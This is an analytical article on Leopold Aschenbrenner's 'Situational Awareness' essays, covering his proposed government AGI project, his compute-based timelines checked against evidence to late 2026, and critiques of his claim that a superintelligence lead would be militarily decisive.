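# The National AGI Project Proposed in "Situational Awareness": The Argument and Its Critics

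## The essays and the plan they set out

*Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead* is a 165-page series of essays on the near future of artificial intelligence (AI). Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher at the AI company OpenAI, put it online in June 2024. He predicts that by about 2027 AI systems will be able to do the work of an AI researcher or engineer, which is what he means by artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that far more capable systems will follow by 2030. He expects the United States government to respond by taking charge of their development, in an effort he calls The Project. His model for it is the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. In *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into profit*, a Fortune magazine profile, Sharon Goldman (2025) reports that investors, policymakers and national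 security officials passed the essays around.

### The author and his interests

Aschenbrenner grew up in Germany, entered Columbia University at 15 and graduated as valedictorian at 19. He then worked for the FTX Future Fund, a charity financed by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, until Bankman-Fried's exchange collapsed in November 2022. In 2023 he joined OpenAI's new Superalignment team, which looked for methods of alignment (making an AI system reliably do what its developers or users intend) that would still work on systems much smarter than the people supervising them.

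OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024, and the two sides disagree about why. The company said he had leaked internal information. Two months later, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Aschenbrenner said the supposed leak was a brainstorming document about the safety and security measures OpenAI would need on the way to AGI. He said he had removed a reference to a future computing cluster and then sent the document to three outside researchers for comment, which he described as normal practice at OpenAI. By his account, when he pressed the company to identify the confidential part, it pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028.

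He put more weight on an earlier memo, in which he had warned that OpenAI's defences against theft by foreign governments were far too weak. After a security incident he showed the memo to members of the board, and the human resources department formally warned him for doing so. He says that when the company dismissed him, it told him the memo was the reason he was being fired rather than just warned. An OpenAI spokesperson denied this. Goldman reports that the company says the concerns he raised "did not lead to his separation" and disputes many of his other claims about its security. Both accounts come from interested parties, and they agree on little beyond the fact that he shared the memo.

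He told Patel that a company lawyer had asked him whether the government should be involved in AGI. He also said the company later held it against him that he had discussed his view that AGI would become a government project with outsiders, including one at a think tank. So he seems to have held the essays' central thesis while he was still an employee.

Aschenbrenner launched a hedge fund, Situational Awareness LP, alongside the essays. It bets on AGI mostly through shares in chip makers, data-centre operators and power companies. Its first backers included the investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross and the founders of the payments company Stripe. Its director of research is the AI forecaster Carl Shulman, whom Aschenbrenner thanks at the front of the essays. The fund's assets peaked at $45 billion in 2026. A fall in AI shares that July forced it to sell its public holdings to the investment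 firm Citadel, and it shrank to about $10 billion, according to Business Standard's *AI hedge fund back in market after near-collapse, bets on tech stocks* (2026). About half of what remained was in Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, according to *Mega-bulish für die Anthropic-Aktie* (2026) on the German finance site finanzen.net. Aschenbrenner's wife, Avital Balwit, is chief of staff to Anthropic's chief executive, which wallstreetONLINE's *Kurz vor dem Anthropic-IPO* treats as a compliance risk. Despite the losses, he repeated his forecast to investors that November, Dina (2026) reports in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*.

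Critics see a conflict of interest. If investors and officials believe the essays, money flows to the companies in Aschenbrenner's portfolio, and under the plan Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power. One former OpenAI researcher told Goldman that many people agree with his arguments but disapprove of his raising money off AGI hype, "even if the hype is justified". Another thought that Aschenbrenner had either stopped worrying about the danger AI poses to humanity or was being disingenuous. Some former colleagues suspect that he was preparing the fund before he left OpenAI. These critics spoke anonymously. His friend Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, describes the fund as a way to gain credibility by staking money on a sincere conviction, and a spokesperson says that nearly all of Aschenbrenner's net worth is in it.

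The financial interest is real, but it only partly fits the essays' conclusion. A holder of AI shares gains when people believe in rapid progress and spend heavily on it, but a stake in a private laboratory could easily lose value if the government absorbed the laboratories. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, the commentator Philipp Dubach (2026) interprets the fund as a hedge, a way to collect private gains before the state takes over. On that reading, the interest should make readers more wary of the forecasts about speed and investment than of the argument for state control.

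### The argument in seven steps

The series has five parts. The first covers the path from today's models to AGI, and the second covers what comes after AGI. The third discusses four challenges: building enormous computing clusters, securing the laboratories, aligning systems smarter than humans, and staying ahead of China. The fourth describes The Project, and the fifth is a short conclusion. Aschenbrenner does not number his premises, but his argument runs as follows.

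1. AGI will arrive around 2027. Computing power and the efficiency of algorithms have each been growing by about half an order of magnitude a year (an order of magnitude, or OOM, is a factor of ten). He extends both trends and adds the gains from turning chatbots into agents that can work like remote employees.
2. Superintelligence, AI much more capable than the best humans in nearly every intellectual task, will follow soon after. Once AI systems can do AI research, hundreds of millions of copies could compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year. This rapid acceleration is the intelligence explosion.
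3. Superintelligence will give its owner a decisive military advantage, enough to defeat a rival at little cost. He thinks that a lead of months could settle a conflict and that the whole existing US arsenal will probably be obsolete by the early 2030s.
4. China is able to compete. He considers it capable of building power plants and data centres faster than the United States, and of taking whatever research it cannot do itself.
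5. The laboratories cannot protect their secrets. These are the model weights (the file of numbers that makes up a trained model, so that whoever copies it has the model) and the unpublished methods behind them. Against the full effort of Chinese intelligence, he thinks, a private company probably cannot make itself secure enough.
6. Private firms are unfit to command such a technology. No chief executive should hold the equivalent of a nuclear arsenal, he argues, and commercial rivalry would push firms to rush through the intelligence explosion.
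7. Therefore the government will have to run the effort, as The Project.

The argument depends on some premises more than others. Aschenbrenner thinks the security problem is "in some sense" enough by itself to require a government project. Someone who doubts the premise about China could still object to chief executives having military power, and would mainly lose the reason to hurry. But almost everything depends on the premise about superintelligence's military importance. If superintelligence turned out to be a valuable commercial technology with some military uses, the usual arrangement of private developers, regulators and defence contracts would look adequate, and weak security would be expensive but not fatal.

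The list also leaves out an assumption that the conclusion needs, that people can control superintelligence at all, since a chain of command is useless over a system that does not obey it. Aschenbrenner regards alignment as unsolved but solvable, and Dubach counts controllable AI among the three conditions the case for The Project depends on. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI and takes the risk of losing control very seriously, thinks this is where the essays go most wrong. In *On Dwarkesh's Podcast with Leopold Aschenbrenner*, he calls the optimism about alignment dangerously mistaken and warns that it could cause a policy meant to help to do harm instead.

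### What he predicts and what he recommends

Aschenbrenner makes two claims about The Project, and they need different evidence. He forecasts that the government will be running some such effort by 2027 or 2028, whatever anyone thinks of it. He also judges that, among the available options, The Project is "the only sane one". He gives priority to the forecast, writing that "my main claim is not normative, but descriptive."

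The forecast could come true even if the six premises are false, as long as officials come to believe them in time and act. The recommendation is sound only if the premises are true and a government project is better than the alternatives. A reader can accept either claim and reject the other. A libertarian might expect Washington to seize control and deplore it, while someone who wants The Project might doubt that Washington will ever start it. The text blurs the two claims, since a sentence such as "we will need the government" can be read as both a prediction and advice. Aschenbrenner also uses the forecast to support the advice. He reasons that if a government project is coming anyway, it had better start early and be competently run, though he admits he has no great confidence that it will be.

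Aschenbrenner expects a series of events to push the government toward a national project. AI companies become extremely valuable, and AI agents begin to automate office work. Frightening demonstrations follow, perhaps of a model that helps a novice make a biological weapon or hacks critical systems. The discovery of Chinese spies in the laboratories might add to the alarm. Around 2026 or 2027, officials start to ask whether the country needs a Manhattan Project for AGI. He compares this with the spring of 2020, when American leaders went from playing down Covid to shutting the country and appropriating more than a tenth of GDP within a few weeks.

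Zvi draws the opposite lesson from Covid. He says the government acted only after it was too late to stop the spread, and that after a similar delay on Aschenbrenner's timetable, officials would find that they were no longer in charge. He adds that a laboratory might hide its progress. Patel had suggested in the interview that a company with automated researchers could use them only to build better AI, leaving little for outsiders to notice until very late. Aschenbrenner answered that the change would be more gradual and visible. The essays don't rule out Zvi's scenario, which is a serious problem for a forecast that depends on the government noticing.

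Aschenbrenner is much less definite about the form The Project will take than about whether it will happen. He says it "doesn't need to look like literal nationalization", though it might. He expects something closer to defence contracting, with the Pentagon dealing with the laboratories somewhat as it deals with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. The cloud companies, the laboratories and the government might form a joint venture, which the laboratories would join more or less voluntarily, and Congress would pay for much of it. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. In the interview with Patel he gave the companies the leading role and likened the arrangement to Operation Warp Speed, the US government's partnership with drug companies to produce Covid vaccines. He notes in the essays that no private company may possess a complete nuclear weapon, so his plan would give companies an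 unusually large role in a weapon of mass destruction. Dubach describes the plan as a call for the largest peacetime nationalization in American history. This overstates what Aschenbrenner asks for on ownership but is more accurate on control, because he wants the government "at the helm" whatever the contractual arrangements.

The forecast of "some form of government AGI project" is loose enough to be hard to score. Defence contracts and security rules might satisfy it, or it might require merged laboratories and trillions from Congress, which would make it a much bolder prediction. Patel said he had asked people who work on AI policy in Washington how likely nationalization was. They called it very difficult, but when he asked about superintelligence, they supposed it would happen. Aschenbrenner replied that this summarized his view. The exchange is weak evidence, since it reports a few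 unnamed people answering a hypothetical question, but it does show how much the forecast depends on whether officials first accept the technical premises.

### The Manhattan Project as a template

Aschenbrenner's history begins with the physicist Leo Szilard, who saw the possibility of an atomic bomb before most of his colleagues did. By Aschenbrenner's account, other scientists dismissed the idea as remote and mocked Szilard's pleas to keep the research secret. In 1939 Szilard drafted a letter warning President Roosevelt, which Albert Einstein sent. The government set up an Advisory Committee on Uranium, but little happened. Enrico Fermi, whose experiments were essential, waited months for a grant of $6,000, about $135,000 in today's money. Szilard believed that official sluggishness delayed the project by at least a year. In March 1941, by Aschenbrenner's dating, the British government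 concluded that a bomb was inevitable, and the American committee ignored its report for months. The United States did not begin a full-scale effort until December 1941.

He takes two lessons from this. A small group of specialists can be right years before the authorities listen, and once persuaded, the authorities act on an enormous scale. The parallel is flattering to the people he calls situationally aware, a few hundred by his count, mostly in San Francisco and the AI laboratories. But he chose this single case because it turned out that way, and other alarms raised by scientists have not led to crash programmes. The United States also entered the Second World War that same December, so it is unclear from his account how much of the change of pace came from scientific agreement and how much from the war. Zvi makes the broader point that the Allies spent heavily only once the fighting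 had started, although many people had seen it coming.

When Patel pointed out that many of the atomic scientists came to regret rushing to build the bomb, Aschenbrenner said they were wrong to regret it. In his view, great powers were always going to build nuclear weapons, and the American lead allowed the United States to create an order in which few countries had them. He applies that judgement to AI.

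### AGI realism

The last part of the essays calls this outlook "AGI realism" and gives it three tenets. The first is that superintelligence is a matter of national security. The second is that America must lead, which Aschenbrenner takes to mean building the computing clusters on American soil and not pausing development. The third is that the country must not botch the development of superintelligence, since both war and loss of control over the systems could be catastrophic.

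He contrasts this with the views of two camps. He calls the first the doomers, who think advanced AI will very probably destroy humanity and want to halt its development. He credits them with seeing AGI coming long before others did, but says they have lost touch with how the technology works and ignore the threat from authoritarian states. The second camp is the e/accs, or effective accelerationists, who want AI to progress as fast as possible. He agrees that progress must continue, but thinks they avoid the question of risk by implicitly assuming that AI will never be more than clever chatbots.

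Both portraits describe extremes. Aschenbrenner's example of a doomer is someone who puts the odds of catastrophe at 99% and wants an indefinite pause, but plenty of people who worry about AI hold neither view. Zvi, who shares the worry, thanked Aschenbrenner for setting out his views in detail and called him a worthy opponent, but objected that he gives cooperation with China almost no chance. Goldman found that safety researchers were divided over the essays. Some agreed with most of the predictions and were glad to see them reach a larger audience, while others felt that one of their own had turned their warnings into a sales pitch for investors.

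## Testing the timetable: AGI by 2027, superintelligence by 2030

The urgency in Aschenbrenner's plan comes from its dates. If AGI were thirty years away, the US government could try milder measures than The Project and see how they worked. He shows enough of the reasoning behind his dates for a reader to check it.

### Counting the OOMs

Gains measured in OOMs can be added instead of multiplied. A threefold gain is about half an OOM, and a hundredfold gain is two. Aschenbrenner uses public data to estimate that computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow by half an OOM a year. His figure for computing power comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. That rate has held for a decade and a half, mainly because companies kept paying for bigger clusters. Algorithms count on the same scale because a better training method reaches the same performance with less compute.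 On ImageNet, an image-recognition test, researchers cut the compute needed for a given score at about that rate between 2012 and 2021. Epoch AI finds a similar rate for language models, but that estimate is less certain because the leading laboratories have stopped publishing their methods. Aschenbrenner calls the product of computing power and algorithmic efficiency "effective compute".

Four years of both trends gives 2 + 2 = 4 OOMs, a factor of 10,000, but he forecasts a factor of about 100,000 for the four years after GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. He never writes out the sum that produces the extra factor of ten, but it probably comes from his estimate for compute. He expects 1 to 3 OOMs from algorithms, with a best guess of 2. For compute, he thinks 2 OOMs are "very likely" by the end of 2027, and 3 are "plausible" if someone builds a cluster costing $100 billion or more. The total ranges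 from 3 to 6 OOMs, and his best guess is about 5, which requires the "plausible" 3 OOMs from compute if algorithms contribute 2. A more charitable reading is that he counts from August 2022, when OpenAI finished training GPT-4. The end of 2027 is five years and four months later, which gives a little over 5 OOMs at one OOM a year.

The difference between four and five orders of magnitude (OOMs) matters because Aschenbrenner predicts a repeat of the jump from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-4. By his count, that jump took 4.5 to 6 OOMs, with 3.5 to 4 from compute and 1 to 2 from algorithms, so another five would match it and four would fall slightly short. He compares the earlier jump to going from a preschooler to a smart high-schooler, and he expects the next one to reach the level of PhDs and experts. No formula converts OOMs into school years, so he relies on models' steady past improvement with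 scale, and he admits that the comparison is highly imperfect.

Aschenbrenner then adds "unhobbling", or fixing the handicaps that stop a model from using what it has learned. Early chatbots had to answer maths problems immediately. Letting them work step by step, a method called chain of thought, was worth more than a tenfold increase in effective compute on such problems. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that GPT-4's score on its agent tasks rose from 5% for the base model to 20% with the extra training OpenAI gave it before release, and to nearly 40% with better training, tools and supporting software.

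The handicap that interested Aschenbrenner most was models' lack of time to think. In 2024 a model could reason coherently over a few hundred tokens (fragments of words), which he equates with a few minutes of human thought. Millions of tokens would equal months of thought and take about four orders of magnitude (OOMs) more compute during use. Jones (2021) found that in the board game Hex, 1.2 OOMs of extra compute during use could replace one OOM of training compute, so Aschenbrenner guesses that four OOMs might be worth three of training.

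Aschenbrenner's best prediction was that models would learn to reason at length before answering. OpenAI released such a model, o1, within months, and Dubach credits him with predicting a category of model that did not yet exist. But Dubach also notes that laboratories have since drawn more of their gains from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes, than from larger initial training runs. This weakens the arithmetic behind the timetable, because if progress now comes from a different process, the gains from GPT-2 to GPT-4 are a poorer guide to what another order of magnitude of effective compute would add.

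### A decade of research in a year

Aschenbrenner's argument for the step from AGI to superintelligence requires AI systems to master only one job, AI research. A researcher reads papers, thinks of experiments, writes the code and interprets the results, all at a computer, so slow progress in robotics would not delay the transition.

Aschenbrenner estimates how many automated researchers the chips of 2027 could run. Tens of millions of graphics processors, at about $1 an hour each, would produce about a trillion tokens an hour at 2024 prices. If a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour, that equals the output of nearly 200 million people. Keeping half the chips for experiments leaves 100 million. The remaining chips could instead run fewer researchers at higher speed, say one million at a hundred times human pace, compared with the few hundred researchers at a leading laboratory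 in 2024.

Aschenbrenner concludes that research effort would increase about a millionfold but that progress would speed up only tenfold. At 0.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year, algorithms improve by five OOMs in a decade, and at ten times that pace they would do so in one year. He also puts the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4 at five OOMs, so a system as good as the best human researchers would improve by that much again within about a year.

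The outcome depends on the tenfold figure, which is a judgement rather than a calculation. The automated researchers would have no more chips for experiments than people had, so they would have to learn ten times as much from the same compute. Colleagues at the laboratories told Aschenbrenner that researchers could save three to ten times the compute on most projects just by avoiding bugs and running only worthwhile experiments. He adds that the automated researchers would have read every paper and could learn to predict results from small tests. His friend James Bradbury objected that tens of thousands of academics already do machine-learning research but contribute little to the frontier because they lack compute. Aschenbrenner replies that most of them worked on the wrong problems and did not know the laboratories' methods, but he accepts that limited compute is the most serious bottleneck.

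Aschenbrenner also has to show that good ideas will not become scarce too quickly. As rough evidence, he notes that algorithms improved about a hundredfold in four years while a laboratory's research staff grew perhaps tenfold. If a hundredfold gain supplies a hundred times more automated labour, and the next such gain needs only ten times more, each gain produces more than enough labour for the next. But this credits the whole gain to the extra staff, when the laboratories' stock of chips was also growing fast. In an intelligence explosion, that stock would stay nearly fixed while the number of researchers grew enormously. So he probably overrates what labour can do alone, although with a millionfold increase in labour, his argument could hold even if his estimate is far off.

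Partial automation would speed up research much less. If machines did 70% of a job instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, the whole job would go only about 3.3 times faster. Aschenbrenner therefore also offers a slower schedule. In its first stage, 2026/27, which is now under way, automated engineers with blind spots speed up research by 1.5 to 2 times. In 2027/28, systems do more than 90% of the work and the speed-up passes 3 times. Research reaches the tenfold pace in 2028/29, leading to superintelligence in the same period.

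### The forecasts against the record

At least two reviews have checked the essays' claims against later evidence. Nathan Delisle (2025) compared the OOM estimates with public data to June 2025 in *Situational Awareness: A One-Year Retrospective* and found that they mostly held up. He called the work inherently noisy and asked readers to scrutinize his sections on algorithms, unhobbling and hardware most closely. Jamie Harris (2026) had Anthropic's AI model Claude do most of the grading for *How did Leopold do?*, which checked the main claims against evidence to March 2026. Some of the evidence is newer than these reviews. *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Axios, 2026) relied on unnamed sources. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) covered all of the four firms' capital spending, not just AI. *Largest AI data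 centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (Epoch AI, 2026) ranked sites by electrical power.

| Forecast | Due | Record by October 2026 | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models outpace college graduates, and PhDs at raw problem-solving | 2025/26 | By Dubach's figures, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scores 94.3% on GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions; PhDs in the field get about 80% | Met on exams |
| A big technology company earns $100 billion a year from AI | About mid-2026 | Harris found a best figure of $60 billion in March; Axios put OpenAI near $70 billion in September | Late |
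| First $10 trillion company | Soon after that revenue | Dubach has Nvidia at $5.2 trillion in May | About halfway |
| AI investment of about $500 billion a year | 2026 | Four firms alone planned about $725 billion of capital spending | Ahead |
| Largest training cluster draws about 1 gigawatt | About 2026 | Epoch AI puts the largest operating AI data centre, Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts | On time |
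| Models trained on a $100 billion cluster | 2027/28 | Companies are building sites of several gigawatts | Not yet due |
| Drop-in remote workers | 2027/28 | Harris found agents that use tools well but no such worker | Not yet due |
| AGI, then superintelligence | 2027, then 2030 | Neither has arrived | Open |

The revenue miss is smaller than it looks. Aschenbrenner started from reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue had doubled from $1 billion to $2 billion in the six months to February 2024. Doubling every six months would bring it to about $75 billion by late September 2026 and $100 billion around the end of the year. If the Axios figure is right, OpenAI is close to that trend. Aschenbrenner rounded the trend up and applied it to large companies such as Google and Microsoft. Dubach found in May that Google had not reached $100 billion.

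Aschenbrenner's clearest error was expecting open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, to fall behind as methods became secret and clusters more expensive. *Situational Awareness: a two year scorecard* (2026) grades this forecast as the one plain miss, with three others on track, two open and two too early to grade. On a companion site, the same author puts the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 and Qwen only three to six months behind the frontier. A commenter on Harris's evaluation objects that Chinese laboratories keep up by distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If so, Aschenbrenner may have been right that catching up independently is hard, but he was wrong about how far behind the open models would be.

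The entries for work and money should count for more than the exam scores, because the argument depends on systems that can do jobs. Aschenbrenner expected performance at work to lag behind exam scores. He wrote that companies would struggle to fit half-capable models into their routines, then find a true remote worker far easier to employ. Harris thinks companies' current struggles fit that account. They would also fit a world in which the remote worker never arrives, so they are weak evidence until it does.

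### How fast the models are improving

METR's time horizon is the best-known attempt to measure progress toward longer jobs. METR times skilled people on a set of mainly software tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR (2026), in *Time Horizon 1.1*, put GPT-4 at 3.5 minutes and estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months over the longer record. Newer estimates from the UK AI Security Institute (2026), in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, and Anthropic (2026), in *When AI builds itself*, are somewhat slower, at about four months. By May, METR had reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but METR considers any value above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few long tasks.

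Sixteen hours is two working days, and a working month is about ten times longer. If the length of task AI can complete doubles every four months, it would reach a working month in a little over a year, around the middle of 2027, which is close to Aschenbrenner's date. But METR's sixteen-hour figure is for a 50% success rate on tasks with a clear endpoint, and an employee would need to succeed more often than that to keep a job. The estimate also extends the trend beyond the range where METR considers its measurements reliable.

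Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI finds that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at roughly 15 points a year. The best score was 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year, so the pace has been steady since the 2024 acceleration. If automated research were already doubling the speed of progress, the score ought to be rising faster again, and so far it isn't. However, the index would show such a change late because it tracks released models, not work inside the laboratories. It also doesn't measure how useful a model is at work.

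The companies' own figures on automated research have risen much faster. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In a September post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic used ratings by its own models to estimate that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. In *Research acceleration*, OpenAI (2026) announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that completes well-defined tasks of a few days while people choose what to work on. In *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, Help Net Security (2026) reported that people still had to step in during more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks done by OpenAI's agents.

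These figures measure the share of the work that machines do, not how much faster research goes. If Claude did its 26% instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast, which is below the 1.5 to 2 times that Aschenbrenner tentatively projected for 2026/27. On the same assumptions, doubling the pace would require automating at least half the work. The share is rising steeply and may reach half, but the last tasks to be automated are likely to be the hardest, as he says.

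### What the sceptics said in 2024

Two months after the essays appeared, Trent Kannegieter (2024) set out the sceptics' case in *AI Timelines and National Security*, published on Lawfare, a law and national security website. He argued that the forecast depends on several leaps of faith, any of which would take new tools and more time. Later events have supported some of these leaps more than others.

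Kannegieter was most emphatic that language models cannot reason. He wrote that they match patterns in their training data and fail on new problems. His evidence included the Abstract Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of visual puzzles on which the best model then scored 43% and people averaged 84%. Whether or not models reason, they can now solve nearly all of these puzzles. ARC Prize Foundation (2026), which runs the test, verified a score of 97.5% for Claude Opus 5. The foundation released a harder, interactive version in March 2026. The best model initially scored about 0.5% on it, while people solved everything. By September GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% on the standard set-up.

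He also objected that calling GPT-4 a smart high-schooler hides how unlike people models are. A model can write a grocery list in iambic pentameter, which a student can't, but it may also make mistakes a student wouldn't, such as suggesting glue to thicken pizza sauce. SimpleBench tests this kind of common sense, with questions such as how many ice cubes remain in a hot frying pan after three minutes. Advanced high-school students score about 75%, and o1 scored about half that. *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb* (2026) reports that the first models have now reached roughly human level, but cautions that developers can tune models to a test in ways that don't carry over. Models' abilities are still uneven, which is a good reason to distrust any scale that runs from preschooler to PhD.

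Kannegieter's objection about data was partly right. Analysts expected high-quality public text to run out around 2028, and he thought Aschenbrenner had offered only faith that someone would find a way around the shortage. Aschenbrenner had conceded "a very real chance things stall out" and guessed that the solution would be something like self-play. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers has since made up for much of the shortage, though it works best where a computer can do the checking, as in mathematics and code. Kannegieter also argued that most expertise was never written down and that some experts could not write theirs down if they tried. That objection applies more strongly to other white-collar work.

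Kannegieter also argued that no one had a solution to hallucinations, the confident fabrications that language models produce. A research agent that invents a result and then builds on it soon becomes useless. Even an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a hundred steps without a mistake only about 37% of the time. But METR has seen horizons grow from minutes to many hours, which would not have happened if errors were piling up unchecked. Models now catch a good share of their own mistakes, but not enough for people to leave them alone with important work, so on that point Kannegieter's objection still stands.

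### What forecasters expect

Kannegieter preferred the dates from a large survey of AI researchers. On average, they estimated a 50% chance of automating work such as AI research by about 2060, and of automating all human labour by some point in the 2100s. He warned that the sample might lean toward people who expect fast progress.

More recent forecasts put AGI sooner, but still well after Aschenbrenner's date. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports an April and May survey of the institute's expert panel. The median panellist gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming AGI does arrive by then, the experts' median date was 2050, and the median among superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate prediction) was 2047. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the July 2026 median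 for the first general AI system was October 2032. According to *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* (The Decoder, 2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave about a 60% chance in May that an AI system would build its own successor with no human involvement by the end of 2028. Clark has an obvious interest in AI progress, but he also has a view of the work that the panel lacks.

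These dates refer to different events. The institute asked its panel to imagine AI that beats 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Aschenbrenner's intelligence explosion needs only AI that does AI research, which could come many years before AI that outdoes most lawyers, diplomats and therapists. A panellist could consistently give 2050 for the first and a far earlier date for the second. The institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The panel's date is therefore good evidence that many informed people doubt AI will take over office work in general this decade, but weaker evidence against automated AI research by 2028.

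By Aschenbrenner's own reasoning, the most likely year for AGI is late in this decade, but if this decade's growth in effective compute is not enough, AGI could take decades longer. He thinks the 2020s are exceptional, with growth of about ten orders of magnitude, because companies can raise their spending from millions to hundreds of billions of dollars only once. After a trillion-dollar cluster, spending can grow little faster than the economy. By then, chip designers will also have made the large one-time gains from specialising chips for AI, and most of the available talent will already be in the field. He calls the period that follows a "slow slog". Kannegieter argues that even a ten-year delay would change what governments should do, because researchers could make progress on safety, countries could build trust, and no one would need to rush into nationalising laboratories.

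## Judging whether a lead in superintelligence would win wars

Aschenbrenner wants the United States to hurry because he expects the first country with superintelligence to dominate all the others. He thinks a country can usually make up for falling behind in a military technology, such as stealth aircraft or hypersonic missiles, with strengths elsewhere. But he compares superintelligence with the atomic bomb, and thinks a country without it would have no way to compensate.

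### From faster research to a won war

Aschenbrenner's argument starts with billions of automated scientists, engineers and technicians, each smarter than the best human ones. He thinks they could make a century of military progress in less than ten years if their owner put them to work on weapons. If the twentieth century had moved at that pace, he argues, an army with horses, rifles and trenches would have had modern tanks within a couple of years, supersonic aircraft and nuclear missiles a couple of years later, and stealth and precision weapons a couple of years after that.

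Aschenbrenner also argues that once robots can do physical work, factories could multiply with little human labour, making growth of tens of percent a year plausible. An economy growing 30% a year would be nearly 14 times larger after a decade, while one growing 3% would be about a third larger. The country in the lead would therefore have far more weapons, as well as better ones.

Aschenbrenner usually says that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the US-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War, which he puts at 20 to 30 years of technology. A lead of two or three years would amount to that much if weapons research ran ten times as fast as it does now.

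Aschenbrenner also calls it plausible that a lead of "mere months" could be decisive if the intelligence explosion is rapid. The same arithmetic doesn't support this. Six months at ten times the usual pace is five years of progress, and armies with equipment five years apart fight on fairly equal terms. Six months of 30% annual growth would add only about 14% to output, so extra factories wouldn't decide the war either. A lead of months would be decisive only if AI suddenly went from matching people to far outclassing them. He suggests that the first superintelligences might then be enough to win before they were widely deployed, for example by hacking that shuts down an enemy's forces.

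Aschenbrenner concedes that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction would slow progress, but he argues that the leader would need only a few decades' worth of ordinary inventions. His estimate of a tenfold speedup, however, was for research on algorithms, which happens on computers. Weapons researchers also have to build prototypes, test them in the field and manufacture the ones that work. His safety advice would slow the leader too. He would keep the first superintelligences isolated and doing research, and field only particular technologies they had invented. He thinks events may soon force governments to be less careful, but a country that followed his advice would give up some of the advantage he expects from a short lead.

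The premise has support in military circles. In *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University Press, Zweibelson (2026) ranks AGI above nuclear weapons and adopts Aschenbrenner's comparison with the step from the atomic bomb to the hydrogen bomb. The history of that step should make both writers more cautious, because the United States tested a hydrogen bomb first, in 1952, but did not come to dominate the Soviet Union, which already had atomic bombs and soon had hydrogen bombs too.

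### The Gulf War comparison

Aschenbrenner's main historical evidence is the Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, and attackers normally want three to five times as many troops as dug-in defenders. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. By his figures, it lost 292 dead and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks. He credits technology that was better but not unfathomably so, such as guided munitions, early stealth, and tank sights that worked in darkness and dust.

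The Gulf War is a less clear-cut example than Aschenbrenner's account suggests. The 100-hour ground war followed six weeks of bombing, which destroyed about half of Iraq's tanks in the theatre. Aschenbrenner also says the coalition barely matched Iraq in numbers, but Biddle (1996) finds in *Victory Misunderstood* that it clearly outnumbered the Iraqi forces in the theatre as a whole. In several key battles, though, the coalition faced Iraqi units of equal or greater size and won just as easily.

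Biddle, a defence analyst, argues that technology alone could not have produced this result. US Marines attacked in tanks designed in the 1960s, without the Army's newest sights and armour, and lost fewer tanks than the Army. At the Army's training centre in the Mojave Desert, units with the newest tanks almost always lose mock battles to a highly skilled resident force that plays an enemy equipped with older Soviet models.

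He attributes much of the difference to Iraqi mistakes. The Republican Guard, Iraq's best troops, piled loose sand around their vehicles instead of digging them into the ground. In the flat desert, the piles revealed their positions from thousands of metres away, and tank rounds went straight through the sand. Their outposts failed to warn the main force that the Americans were coming. After weeks of air attack, crews had also learned to run for the shelters at the first explosion, so many tanks were probably empty when the ground attack began.

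Analysts reconstructed one engagement, the Battle of 73 Easting, vehicle by vehicle in a computer simulation. In the real battle, US cavalry wrecked 113 Iraqi armoured vehicles and lost one to enemy fire. The analysts could then rerun the battle with the Iraqi mistakes corrected or the American advantages removed.

| Simulated battle | US vehicles lost |
|---|---|
| As fought, with both Iraqi mistakes | 2 |
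| Iraqis dig in properly and get a warning | Almost 50 |
| Iraqis dig in properly but get no warning | 5 |
| Iraqis get a warning but don't dig in | About 2 |
| Both Iraqi mistakes, but US forces lack thermal sights and control of the air | 40 |
| Both Iraqi mistakes, but US forces arrive strung out | More than 25 |

When both Iraqi mistakes were corrected, the Americans lost more than 70% of their vehicles despite keeping all their technology. Correcting only one barely helped the Iraqis. Biddle concludes that advanced weapons do severe damage to armies that commit errors but make little difference between equally skilled armies.

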